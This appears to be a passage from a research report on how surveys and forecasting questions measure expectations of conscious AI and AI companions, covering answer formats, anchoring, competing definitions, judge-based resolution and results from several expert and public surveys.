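|---|---|---|
| from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The critic in the forum post says the wording changed the estimate by a factor of 750,000, and the arithmetic is right (15 million divided by 20). For extinction caused by AI, the factor is 600,000.

However, the second survey changed the answer format and also added a list of examples, several of them extremely unlikely, so "wording" doesn't quite describe the change. The published comparison can't show how much each contributed, but the examples probably had a large effect. Someone who feels that extinction is much less likely than being killed by lightning now has to give odds well below 1 in 300,000. Few people would think to type 0.0000067%, which is how they would have had to express the second survey's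 median answer in the first format.

A commenter under the Institute's announcement suggested a way to test whether the examples or the "1 in X" format lowered the answers. One group would see the same rare events, with their probabilities written as percentages, and answer in percentages. Another would see ordinary events, such as a die landing on 5 or two people in a room of ten sharing a birthday, and answer "1 in X". If the first group's answers also fell to one in millions, the examples would be responsible.

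Research on how people read probabilities also gives some reason to expect the format to matter. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a risk as smaller when it is given as a percentage rather than a frequency, so "5%" seems less risky than "1 in 20". A respondent who wants to convey that something is very unlikely might therefore accept 1% but find "1 in 100" much too high. However, the research concerns people reading a number, whereas the Institute's respondents had to produce one, and nothing in it suggests a difference anywhere near 750,000.

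It is also unclear how far the effect extends to experts. An employee of the Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought it would be weaker among the tournament's participants, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a weaker effect could still be enormous. If the new format cut the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, the superforecasters' 1% would become 1 in 100,000 and the experts' 6% would become about 1 in 170,000. The experts would then no longer be the more worried group.

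In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, a research director at the Institute, says researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. He explains that most of the evidence about good forecasting methods comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%.

For conscious AI, this casts most doubt on the lowest probabilities. Dreksler and colleagues got median answers for 2024 of 1% from AI researchers and 5% from US adults. Those medians might well have been far lower if respondents had been given a "1 in X" box and some examples of rare events. The year by which respondents see a 50% chance of conscious AI is less vulnerable to this problem, as are the Metaculus forecasts of 16% and 25% for a treaty. But anyone who argues that society should act now because experts see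 a 1% chance of conscious AI today is relying on a number that may largely reflect the answer format.

### Which event is the respondent forecasting?

Some differences between answers are reasonable. The Institute's tournament also asked about a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave catastrophe a 20% chance by 2100 and extinction 6%, while the median superforecaster gave them 9% and 1%. Extinction requires more deaths, so it should get the lower probability.

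Respondents can answer the same question with different events in mind without anyone noticing. Earlier writers used "AI risk" to mean anything from people being annoyed by AI to the death of everyone, which made their forecasts almost impossible to compare. Karger says the Institute spent about six months writing definitions, some three pages long.

Questions about AI minds have the same problem because "consciousness", "sentience" and "agency" are often used loosely. Every sentient system is also conscious, so a consistent respondent can't give sentience a higher probability than consciousness for any year, and their 50% date for sentience can't be earlier than their 50% date for consciousness. Agency, the ability to pursue goals, has no fixed place in this order because a system might have either agency or consciousness without the other. Someone who thinks today's AI agents already have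 agency could consistently answer "now" for agency and "never" for consciousness.

Dreksler and colleagues asked about subjective experience instead of using the everyday terms. But a respondent could easily read the examples in their definition, which include pleasure and pain, as requirements. Someone who can imagine a machine with a dim visual experience but not one that feels pain would then answer "never" or give a later date than the definition calls for. Such answers would be about sentience, although the published result is about subjective experience.

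Respondents also have their own theories of what consciousness is for. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether AI systems could reach human-level performance in various roles without subjective experience. Most of the US adults surveyed thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. No role on the list drew that answer from a majority of the AI researchers.

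The order of questions in a poll about AI companions could bring the public's date for conscious AI forward without moving the researchers' date. Suppose a pollster asks when an AI will be as good a therapist as a human, and then when an AI will be conscious. A member of the public who answers "2035" to the first question, and who believes that therapy requires feelings, can't consistently give a later year for the second. Most researchers would feel no such pressure. The poll could therefore show a difference between the groups that another questionnaire wouldn't.

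### Anchors

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number or example one has just seen. Almost every forecasting question contains possible anchors. A fixed-year question that lists 10, 20 and 50 years can unintentionally lead respondents to assume that the event belongs somewhere in that range.

In the forum post about LEAP, the Institute's expert panel, the critic objects to a different kind of anchor. In one question, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked respondents which scenario would best match reality. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee in some homes. The critic thought this minimum was very high and wanted a lowest option in which progress more or less stalled. Calling the existing lowest option "slow"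 might persuade respondents that even slower progress was hardly worth considering.

The panel report's author answered that respondents were choosing the *best match*, so anyone who expected less progress could still pick "slow". Some respondents had complained that the slow scenario had already happened. This is a fair defence of the question as a way of sorting people into three groups, but it doesn't settle whether the descriptions influenced which group people chose. The critic conceded that such an influence can't be measured without giving at least two versions of the question to comparable people. The report's author said the Institute is including such tests in LEAP.

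Anchoring may also help explain why fixed-probability questions produced steeper curves than fixed-year questions. Psychologists who study overconfidence have found a similar pattern with questions that have known answers. People asked for a range they are 90% sure contains the answer usually give one that is too narrow. When other people see those ranges and estimate how likely each is to be right, their estimates are below 90%. People seem to start from a best guess and not move far enough from it, a mistake that is harder to make when the questioner has already chosen the range. If the same thing happens with AI, the fixed-year answers give a better idea of how uncertain respondents are, whichever format gives the better 50% year.

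Anchors should influence people more when they don't have a settled view, and few people have one on machine consciousness. When Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents how confident they were in their forecasts, the median was 51% among AI researchers and 52% among US adults, on a scale where 50% meant "somewhat confident". But few people changed their minds in the Institute's tournament, although it lasted months and paid participants for persuading others. Those participants had volunteered for a long exercise and written out their reasons, so the public can't be expected to hold their views as firmly.

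### Sliders and answer boxes

An answer format can distort a forecast even when everyone understands the question. The December 2025 timeline polls on the Effective Altruism Forum used a slider with 21 positions. One voter chose the fourth position, 2029, as the year the world would "get crazy", but the site displayed the vote as "70% 2026".

The "70% 2026" label probably appeared because the slider was built for agreeing and disagreeing, so it showed how far a vote was from the middle. The fourth of the 21 positions is seven of the ten steps from the middle to the left-hand end, which stood for 2026. A reader would naturally take the label to mean a 70% chance that the event happens in 2026, but the voter meant a 50% chance that it happens by 2029. After another user pointed this out, the voter, who had also created the polls, started adding the year to comments.

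The limited choice of answers had a smaller effect. The median vote for AGI was 2035, but the polls' creator estimated that it would have been about 2034 if people could have chosen dates between the options. Vague terms probably had a larger effect. One voter asked whether "crazy" covered every cause or only AI, and the creator saw the case for both but leaned towards counting only AI. Another decided that the "singularity" required physical resources to double every year or faster and answered 2040, while noting that explosive economic growth might come with AGI or even earlier. That vote could have been years earlier if the voter had read the term differently.

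A report can also misdescribe what respondents were asked to estimate. The LEAP scenario question asked what percentage of the panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The Institute originally reported the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a person would answer 30% for "slow" whether they were 51% or 99% sure that 30% of the panel would choose it. A critic gave the example of someone who thinks there is a 51% chance that a volcano will erupt by 2050. That person should predict that practically all volcanologists will then say it has erupted, so their answer should be about 100%. In December 2025 the Institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

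Even when a question simply asks for a percentage, the answers depend on how people enter them. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared three ways of answering questions about probabilities: typing a number into an open box, clicking on a line from 0% to 100%, and clicking on a similar line where a magnifier appeared after the click. Both lines produced fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% and 100% than the box did, especially among people who were less comfortable with numbers. Answers in all three formats were related to respondents' actual health behaviour and outcomes, and where the formats differed, the relationship was slightly stronger for the lines. Respondents liked the plain line best.

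Answers of 50% are a particular concern in a poll on dates, because "fifty-fifty" can be a considered judgement or a way of saying "I have no idea". Suppose five people put the chance of conscious AI by 2050 at 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80%. The median is 30%, so the group's median estimate doesn't reach 50% until after 2050. If the person who answered 30% feels unsure and types 50% instead, the median becomes 50%, and a journalist could report that the group expects conscious AI by 2050.

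A respondent who believes that no computer could ever be conscious means exactly 0%, and an answer line whose end is hard to click would record that as a small chance. On most health questions, by contrast, a respondent who types 0% is probably rounding, so a format that discourages zeros improves the data.

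## How can a question about conscious AI companions be asked and settled?

Researchers have no agreed test for subjective experience, so nobody can settle a question about conscious AI by examining the AI. Question writers instead base the outcome on people's judgments, such as what one philosopher believes, what ten experts sign or what a panel says. Anyone can check these outcomes, but a forecast of them can be very different from a forecast of conscious AI.

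### An event that people could miss

Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that someone develops an AI system with subjective experience in the coming decades, and to estimate the chance that people would be able to tell. The median answer was 60% among both AI researchers and US adults, and the middle half of the researchers' answers ranged from 30% to 80%. If conscious AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and there is a 60% chance that people could then recognise it, the chance of a recognisable conscious AI by that date is only 30%.

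People could also announce the event when it hasn't happened. In the 2023 AIMS survey of US adults, reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024), 18.8% said that some existing robots or AIs were sentient, 42.2% said that none were and 39.0% were not sure. Either nearly a fifth of adults wrongly thought the event had already happened, or most adults had failed to notice it.

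More humanlike machines might not settle the question. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports experiments in which 3,455 participants imagined dealing with future AI systems indistinguishable from humans in behaviour, appearance and functioning. On average, participants still attributed very little consciousness to the systems.

An AI system's own claim about whether it is conscious is weak evidence, but many people would give it weight. When Dreksler and colleagues asked whose opinion should count in deciding whether an AI has subjective experience, about three-quarters of the AI researchers rated technical AI experts, and neuroscientists and psychologists, as very or extremely important. Only 34% said the same of the AI system itself, compared with 48% of US adults. This difference matters for companions because they talk to their users every day and their makers can train them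 to claim or deny having feelings. The experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad expected only a minority of AI systems without subjective experience to claim it systematically, but if there are very many systems, even a small share could make a lot of false claims.

*The state of AI consciousness research* assumes that researchers can make progress without solving the "hard problem", the puzzle of why any physical process comes with experience. It argues that they can apply the methods of cognitive science to AI systems now and rule out some answers. The creator of the Manifold market *When will I believe an AI is conscious with >66% credence?* suggests asking a language model how similar its experiences of different inputs are, then testing whether its internal activity predicts the answers. The creator thinks this would provide some evidence but doesn't know what would be compelling. Such work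 could make forecasts better informed, but it might never produce the clear result needed to settle a forecasting question.

### What respondents are estimating

Two people with the same expectations about technology can give very different dates because they disagree about whether a computer could be conscious at all.

Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system is organised and what its parts do, not on what it is made of. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants supported this with the gradual replacement argument, in which a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. The person's thinking would stay the same, so if experience required living tissue, it would have to fade or vanish without any change in thinking. Defenders of the argument find that implausible. For a functionalist, forecasting conscious AI mainly means predicting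 when someone will build a system with the right organisation.

Others think that experience may require a biological substrate, something like living tissue. A person who is sure of this should answer "never" for computers, however capable they become. Another respondent might think conscious AI already exists. According to *AI and Consciousness*, integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts form a unified whole, may imply that some current AI systems are slightly conscious.

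Most respondents are unsure. For them

P(conscious AI by year t) = P(it is possible) × P(someone builds it by year t, if it is possible)

Two people might agree that, if conscious AI is possible, it has a 60% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 95% chance by 2100. One is 90% sure that it is possible, which gives an overall chance of 54% by 2050. The other is only 55% sure, which gives 33% by 2050 and 52% by 2100. The dates by which they think conscious AI has a 50% chance of arriving are about half a century apart, even though they disagree only about how likely it is to be possible.

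Among Caviola and Saad's experts, the average probability that digital minds are possible was 86.4%, and the average probability that anyone will ever create one was 70.7%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a chance of about 82% that someone will create a digital mind if it is possible, so these experts were somewhat less sure that a possible digital mind would be created than that digital minds are possible. A group with more believers in the biological view could give much later dates even with the same knowledge of AI.

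### Three definitions

Each of the three main surveys defines the event differently:

- Dreksler and colleagues asked about AI systems with **subjective experience** of any kind or strength. Respondents could reread the definition by hovering over the term.
- Caviola and Saad asked about **digital minds**, including brain simulations, with at least roughly human capacity for welfare. They set that threshold partly because participants might disagree about how much huge numbers of barely sentient systems matter.
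- The AIMS survey asks about **sentient robots/AIs**, which have "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences". It defines robots/AIs as intelligent entities built by humans, with or without a body, and names virtual copies of human brains as an example. The definitions appeared on every page that used the terms.

Here is how the definitions apply to some imaginary systems:

| System | Dreksler and colleagues | Caviola and Saad | AIMS |
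|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that convincingly claims feelings but has no experience | no | no | no |
| Program that sees colours but enjoys and minds nothing | yes | probably not | no |
| Chatbot with faint pleasures and pains | yes | no | yes |
| Chatbot with a human range of joy and suffering | yes | yes | yes |
| Simulated human brain with normal feelings | unclear | yes | yes |

The colour-seeing program gets a "probably not" because most accounts of welfare require something to be good or bad for the system. It is unclear whether the simulated brain meets the first definition because Dreksler and colleagues asked about "AI systems" and didn't say whether a copied brain is one.

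Sentience can't arrive before subjective experience, and, brain simulations aside, a digital mind with human-level welfare can't arrive before either. One of Caviola and Saad's participants noted that the welfare threshold lowered the estimates. But someone who thinks a brain simulation will be conscious long before any chatbot could give AIMS an earlier date than they give Dreksler and colleagues without contradicting themselves, provided they don't count the simulation as an AI system.

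A conscious companion could meet any of these definitions. A user who wonders whether a companion really enjoys their conversations is asking about sentience, so the AIMS definition comes closest to the user's question. But a companion that felt only faint pleasures would also meet that definition, and many people would hesitate to call it conscious.

### Letting people settle the question

Intersubjective resolution settles a question by what a named person or group later says. In the simplest version, one person is the judge. In November 2023, the Metaculus user will_aldred (2023) posted *Will Rob Long believe there is conscious AI before 2030?*, about Robert Long, a philosopher who works on AI welfare. The same user also posted *Will David Chalmers believe there is conscious AI before 2030?*, about a leading philosopher of mind who co-wrote the survey by Dreksler and colleagues. Two years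 later, 28 forecasters put the chance that Long would believe this at 61%, and 18 put the chance for Chalmers at 57%.

These questions are about whether a particular person will change his mind. A well-informed judge will probably follow the evidence better than most people, and someone can ask him what he thinks. But the forecasts are fragile. At the end of 2024, Metaculus showed 25% for Long and 57% for Chalmers. In less than a year, Long's figure rose by 36 percentage points while Chalmers's stayed the same. General news about machine consciousness would probably have moved both figures, so the rise probably reflects something about Long or the few people forecasting him.

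The Chalmers forecast is also hard to square with his own statements. According to *AI and Consciousness*, he argued in 2023 for about 25% confidence in AI consciousness within a decade. If "believe" means thinking something more likely than not, the forecast gave him a 57% chance of reaching at least 50% confidence. His average later estimate would then be at least 28.5%, even if it fell to zero in every other case. A person who expects their estimate to rise from 25% to 28.5% should raise it immediately, so Chalmers couldn't consistently have agreed with the forecasters in 2023. His 25% also covered the period to 2033, three years past their deadline. The forecasters may have taken account of later developments, or they may have expected him to be persuaded whether or not conscious AI exists.

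Requiring several judges makes the outcome depend less on one person. The Manifold market *Will a conscious computer be built before 2050?* uses the rule of ten expert signatures described earlier. The ten must also hold current research posts and have published peer-reviewed work. The market stood at 60% with 12 traders. One trader pointed out that the original wording might invalidate a declaration by 100 qualified experts if a single unqualified person also signed, and the creator changed the rule. The creator also confirmed that a declaration *against* conscious computers would make no difference, so ten signatures could settle the market as "yes" even if a thousand equally qualified experts signed a reply. The relevant fields probably have enough researchers for ten to sign well before most of their colleagues agree, so the market may resolve early.

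A survey of a whole profession avoids that problem. Pablo (2019), in *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, asked Metaculus users to forecast a result on consciousness in future AI systems from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, a large poll of philosophers. The community forecast, from 59 forecasters, was 52.7%, which was 13.5 percentage points above the actual result of 39.19%.

According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 1,785 people took part, and the main percentages show how many accepted or leaned towards an answer. The 39.19% for future conscious AI is a share of philosophers, not a probability that AI will be conscious, and it has no date attached. If the 39% who endorsed the view were each 60% confident and everyone else was 45% confident, the average probability would be about 51%. If everyone else was only 5% confident, the average would be about 26%, but the survey result would be the same.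 *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) gives the share for current AI systems as only 3%, so philosophers did distinguish between current and future AI.

The Metaculus users were wrong about what philosophers would say. That doesn't show they were too optimistic about machine consciousness, because the philosophers may be wrong.

### Predicting colleagues' answers

Pollsters can also ask respondents to predict each other's answers, with the advantage that the outcome is known as soon as the survey closes. Caviola and Saad asked participants to predict their own expert group's median estimate of the probability of digital minds by 2040, and based each participant's pay partly on the accuracy of such predictions.

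| Group | Average prediction | Actual median | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 32% | 50% | 18 too low |
| Digital minds research | 42% | 50.5% | 8.5 too low |
| Philosophy, cognitive science and other academic fields | 33.2% | 35% | 1.8 too low |
| Professional forecasters | 30.4% | 15% | 15.4 too high |
| No specific expertise | 32% | 31.5% | 0.5 too high |

The last two groups had only seven and four members, so their errors don't mean much. Of the larger groups, only the AI research and policy experts had a statistically significant error. The predictions also varied much less than the answers, ranging from about 30% to 42%, while the actual medians ranged from 15% to 50.5%. Most participants seem to have had a rough idea of what an expert would say but little sense of how their own group differed from the others.

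Caviola and Saad suggest several reasons for the low predictions. Participants may have thought they had insights their colleagues lacked, or that their colleagues were too cautious. People who expect digital minds soon may avoid saying so at work, which would make the view seem rarer than it is. Participants may also not have fully accounted for who agrees to take a survey on digital minds.

AI researchers made the opposite mistake in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues. Their median prediction was that the typical AI researcher would put the chance of conscious AI by 2034 at 50%, but the actual median was 25%. Researchers asked instead for the year by which their colleagues would give it a 50% chance were almost exactly right, so how well researchers can predict their colleagues' views seems to depend on the answer format.

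Philosophers had already tried this in 2009, when PhilPapers asked respondents to predict the results of its main survey. The organisers planned to leave out the predictions in 2020 because the 2009 results were well known, although 70 of the 100 planned questions were new.

Peer prediction measures how well people know their colleagues' opinions. If every member of a panel answered 50% and predicted a median of 50%, their predictions would be perfect even if no computer could ever be conscious. Paying respondents for accurate predictions also gives them a reason to predict the conventional answer. This is harmless as long as the pollster asks for their own view separately.

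### What went wrong in the LEAP report

The LEAP panel's question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress didn't separately ask for respondents' own views. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported predicted shares of the panel as probabilities, then corrected this after readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected in November 2025.

The forum user titotal shows how far apart the numbers can be. Imagine a respondent who thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If progress is rapid, this person gives a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. If it isn't, the panel still has a 20% chance of choosing "rapid" by mistake. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

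(23% × 90%) + (77% × 20%) ≈ 36%

That is more than 1.5 times the respondent's own 23%, and nearly half of it comes from cases where the panel is wrong.

LEAP's actual question differed from these in asking for a share of the panel. If 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" in one case and 20% in the other, more likely case, no single answer is right in both, and the best answer depends on the scoring. LEAP penalised the square of the error, so the best answer is 36%, the average weighted by the probability of each case. If it had penalised the size of the error without squaring it, the best answer would have been 20%, the share in the more likely case.

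Few respondents can have worked this out. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and ended without a reminder of what to estimate. One respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading it. In titotal's view, new wording in the report can't fix the problem, because nobody knows which question the respondents thought they were answering.

The Institute asked about the panel partly because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, in which case nobody could score a plain forecast of "rapid progress". Ezra Karger also argued that a panel's judgement is more trustworthy than one person's. He said that even if an expert named Bob will say "rapid" whatever happens, Bob's prediction of what everyone else will say is still useful. Karger added that the report's main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence, so this one question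 made little difference to them. titotal agreed that it made little difference, but replied that one question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. He proposed asking respondents how likely each scenario is, then which one the panel will choose most often, and then how many panelists would agree with them if a given scenario came true.

The problem is worse for conscious AI because the judges may have no good way to tell whether they are right. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that conscious AI will exist by 2030. The forecaster also thinks a particular philosopher would have a 70% chance of believing in it if it existed and a 50% chance if it didn't. The chance that the philosopher will believe in it is then 7% plus 45%, or 52%. So someone who thinks conscious AI is very unlikely can still give a forecast close to the Metaculus figures. If the philosopher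 were equally likely to believe in it either way, the forecast would contain no information about whether conscious AI exists.

This argument assumes that whether an AI is conscious is a matter of fact, which the judges could get wrong. Anthis and colleagues instead treat sentience and consciousness as labels that people place on certain entities, which then gain social status. On that view, widespread belief in conscious AI nearly amounts to its arrival, and a survey could settle when it happened. At least one of Caviola and Saad's participants also raised the possibility that there is no fact of the matter. Someone who agrees should prefer a question about what people will believe, while anyone who thinks that a companion either suffers or doesn't needs both that question and one about whether companions are conscious.

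### Adding "companion"

Every conscious AI companion is a conscious AI, so a conscious companion can't be more likely by any given year than conscious AI of some kind. In symbols

P(conscious companion by year t) = P(conscious AI by year t) × P(at least one is a companion by year t, if conscious AI exists by then)

The same system has to be both conscious and a companion, so a conscious research system and a popular but unconscious companion wouldn't count. A conscious companion therefore can't be more likely by a given year than conscious AI of any kind, and a respondent's 50% date for the companion can't be earlier than their 50% date for conscious AI. For example, a respondent who gives conscious AI a 40% chance by some year, and thinks there is then a 60% chance that at least one conscious system is a companion, should give a conscious companion 24%.

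The probability of a conscious AI companion may be only slightly lower than the probability of any conscious AI. Caviola and Saad's experts gave a median answer of 10% for the share of digital minds that will be designed specifically for social interaction with humans. Only one digital mind has to be a companion, so it would be a mistake to multiply the probability of conscious AI by 10%. If each digital mind independently had a 10% chance of being designed as a companion, the chance of at least one companion would be 65% among 10 digital minds and 99% among 50. Real systems aren't independent, since a company may run millions of copies of one model. But people can also adopt a general chatbot as a companion, which makes it more likely that an early conscious system would be one. Some of the experts listed demand for companions among their reasons to expect digital minds.

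A poll could still get an earlier date for conscious companions than for conscious AI if it asked different people each question. A companion is easier to picture than "an AI system with subjective experience". Most US adults in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues thought an AI therapist would need subjective experience, and people who think so may think the same of a companion. AIMS respondents also thought they should show more moral concern for humanlike companion robots than for AI personal assistants or video game characters. Only exact digital copies of human brains scored higher.

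Companions could also make the judges less reliable. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026) warns that some people may form emotional bonds with AI and therefore ascribe consciousness to it, while others find the idea absurd. If a question depended on what users believe, it could resolve as "yes" because a companion was very appealing, even if the companion had no conscious experience.

It should be much easier to establish whether people use AI companions than whether the companions are conscious, but even a question about use can end without a clear answer. In *What will be the largest customer base of a single romantic AI*, the Metaculus user MaxR (2021) asked how many customers the most popular romantic AI companion would have before 2025. The 83 forecasters arrived at 5.84 million, but the question resolved as "ambiguous" in February 2025, so there was no correct answer to compare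 with their forecast.

Questions like this leave open who counts as a customer. It could be someone who pays, has an account or has used the service in the past month. General chatbots are harder to count because some users treat them as partners and many don't. Companies don't have to publish any of these numbers. LEAP avoided part of the problem by asking what share of adults will *report* using AI for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships at least once a day, which a survey can measure. The median expert forecast was 15% for 2030. A question about conscious companions could measure use the same way, but it would still need a panel or a named judge to decide whether the companions are conscious.

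## When do experts and the public expect conscious AI?

In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers and US adults both gave 2050 as the median year by which conscious AI is as likely as not. The experts whom Caviola and Saad recruited gave a median probability of 50% by the same year. US adults in the second round of the AIMS survey gave a much earlier date, with a median guess that AI would be sentient in five years (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*). Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) reported the first round under the same title.

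Here are the dated forecasts from all three projects. Every figure is a median.

| Fieldwork | Who answered | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2021 | 1,232 US adults (AIMS) | sentient robots or AIs | 10 years away, or 2031 (disputed, see below) |
| Apr–June 2023 | 1,169 US adults (AIMS) | sentient robots or AIs | 5 years away, or 2028 |
| May 2024 | 582 AI researchers (Dreksler and colleagues) | AI with any subjective experience | 1% in 2024, 25% by 2034, 70% by 2100; 50% likely by 2050 |
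| May 2024 | 825 US adults (Dreksler and colleagues) | AI with any subjective experience | 5% in 2024, 30% by 2034, 60% by 2100; 50% likely by 2050 |
| Feb–Mar 2025 | 67 experts (Caviola and Saad) | digital mind with roughly human capacity for welfare | 4.5% by 2025, 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050, 65% by 2100 |

In the two rows from May 2024, the percentages and the 2050 date come from different respondents, because each person received only one answer format.

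### AI researchers and US adults

Medians make each group in the 2024 survey look more united than it was. This table adds the averages in brackets:

| | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| probability for 2024 | 1% (12%) | 5% (16%) |
| probability by 2034 | 25% (34%) | 30% (36%) |
| probability by 2100 | 70% (61%) | 60% (58%) |
| probability of "never" | 10% (29%) | 25% (37%) |
| 10% likely by | 2030 (2059) | 2030 (2108) |
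| 50% likely by | 2050 (2101) | 2050 (2179) |
| 90% likely by | 2100 (2254) | 2075 (2282) |

The average years are of little use, as in the AI Impacts survey, but the average probabilities are more informative. The AI researchers' average for 2024 was 12%, but half of them gave 1% or less, so the other half must have averaged about 24%. Some people who publish on machine learning evidently thought there was a substantial chance that conscious AI already existed in the spring of 2024, which is not apparent from the median of 1%.

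The researchers also disagreed about whether AI will ever be conscious. Half of them put the chance that it never will be at 10% or less, and the other half must have averaged at least 47%.

On average, the US adults gave a combined probability of about 95% to conscious AI arriving by 2100 or never arriving, which left about 5% for a later arrival. The researchers gave a later arrival about twice that probability.

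Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' 50% years (p = .383), but researchers gave "never" a significantly lower probability than the public did. The team knew of no earlier published comparison of the public with AI researchers in general.

These researchers are experts in machine learning, not consciousness, so their agreement with the public on 2050 does not confirm the public's date. The dates probably also match partly because 2050 is a round number. All the median years in the table are multiples of five, and someone with only a vague idea of the date could easily settle on 2050.

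### The reasoning behind the expert panel's dates

Caviola and Saad asked for the probability that someone will have created a digital mind by each of five years, and separately for the probability that anyone ever will. The last column shows how fast the average probability rose from each date to the next.

| | Median | Average | Average rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| by 2025 | 4.5% | 8.3% | |
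| by 2030 | 20% | 25.5% | 3.4 points |
| by 2040 | 40% | 39.8% | 1.4 points |
| by 2050 | 50% | 48.8% | 0.9 points |
| by 2100 | 65% | 62.6% | 0.3 points |
| ever | 73% | 70.7% | |

The panel thought a digital mind was more likely to arrive in any given year before 2030 than in any given year afterwards. One participant reasoned that developers will soon overcome many of the known barriers, so the probability climbs quickly at first. If there is still no digital mind after that, the participant thought, a harder barrier probably remains and may last another 15 to 25 years. Several participants reasoned similarly about AGI, which they expected either soon or not for a long time.

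Other reasons for early dates included the current pace of AI progress, experiments with new architectures, a race between the United States and China, and recent actions by the US government. Some participants also thought consciousness could emerge as an unintended side effect of scaling up models or training them to pursue distant goals.

By far the most common barrier in the written answers was a catastrophe that comes first, such as human extinction or a loss of control over AI. This makes the figure for 2100 harder to interpret. Someone who is 80% sure of digital minds by 2100 if civilisation survives, but sees a 20% chance that a catastrophe prevents them, would answer 64%, very near the panel's median. A reader could attribute the remaining 36% to doubt about machine consciousness, but a good part of it reflects doubt about humanity's survival. The effect is larger for later years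 because the risk of catastrophe accumulates.

Participants also mentioned two other barriers, regulation of AI in general or of digital minds in particular, and a deliberate decision not to create beings to whom we would have obligations. Both depend on politics, so a participant who expects strict rules could give a late date even if they think the technical problem is fairly easy.

Some of the estimates had little basis. One participant based their 2030 estimate on a figure of 0.1% from the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who had offered it as a deliberately conservative lower bound and thought the real chance was much higher. For 2100, the same participant slightly lowered the probability that digital minds would ever arrive. Caviola and Saad emphasized the participants' reasons more than the exact percentages.

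### Will AGI come first?

Caviola and Saad found that 89% of their panel thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. For this question, AGI meant AI that can do nearly all work of economic value at least as well as people. The median probability that digital minds would arrive first was 27.5%, with many answers at or near 0% and another cluster around 50%.

These figures exaggerate the panel's confidence about the order. The question included futures in which digital minds never arrive, so anyone who thought that possible had to give a lower number. The average answer was 30.7%, and the average probability that anyone will ever create a digital mind was 70.7%. Dividing the first by the second suggests that the panel gave digital minds roughly a 43% chance of arriving before AGI, if they arrive at all. This estimate is rough, partly because at least one participant wasn't sure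 whether to assume that they would arrive.

The main argument for AGI coming before digital minds was that companies have much stronger incentives to build systems that do valuable work than systems that feel. Also, if today's models are not conscious, then a good deal of cognitive ability is possible without experience. An AGI could then help researchers build digital minds.

On the other side, a few participants pointed out that AGI might need a robot body to do some kinds of work, but a digital mind probably wouldn't need one. One view was that general intelligence requires emotions, so any AGI would be conscious and some less capable systems might be too. Others thought we can't rule out that digital minds already exist.

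One participant pointed out that before large language models, people expected digital minds to come before AGI, and now they expect the opposite. Perhaps they learned that intelligence can exist without consciousness. Or perhaps AI improved so gradually that people kept raising the bar for consciousness, and would have called today's systems conscious if they had appeared all at once ten years ago. The survey can't show which explanation is right, but if the second is, current forecasts are too late.

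The panel also thought the first digital mind would most likely be a machine learning system, as today's AI companions are. Asked to divide 100% among the possibilities, participants gave an average of 47% to machine learning systems, 18% to brain simulations, 12% to other designs and about 25% to no digital mind at all. They thought brain simulations were the most likely to be capable of experience in principle (median 88%, against 70% for machine learning), but far behind in development.

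The average answer for "never" was about 25% on this question, but the earlier question on whether anyone will ever create a digital mind implied 29%. About seven in ten participants were consistent to within five percentage points across the two questions.

### Why did one US sample say 2028 and another 2050?

AIMS respondents typed how many years away they thought sentient robots or AIs were, or entered a code for "already" or "never". Pauketat and colleagues counted "already" as zero years and excluded "never" answers. Anthis and colleagues report that in 2023, 20% answered "already", 10% answered "never", and the median of the remaining answers was five years.

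Leaving out "never" can't account for much of the early date. If 100 respondents are ordered by their answers, from "already" to "never", the median falls between the 50th and 51st. Without the ten people at the "never" end, it falls between the 45th and 46th. That shift would probably make the date somewhat earlier, but hardly by two decades. The format that produced 2050 had no "never" option either.

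The definitions don't explain the dates, because sentience is the more demanding event and should have the later date. AIMS counts digital copies of human brains, but few people would have expected one by 2028.

A more promising explanation is that the two questions call for different kinds of year. Dreksler and colleagues asked for the year by which the event is 50% likely. AIMS respondents were asked for a guess, with no mention of probability, so they might well have named the single most likely year. These years can be decades apart. In the averages from Caviola and Saad's panel, the most likely individual years are before 2030, but the cumulative probability doesn't reach 50% until after 2050. A person with those beliefs could consistently answer "five years" to AIMS and "2050" to Dreksler and colleagues.

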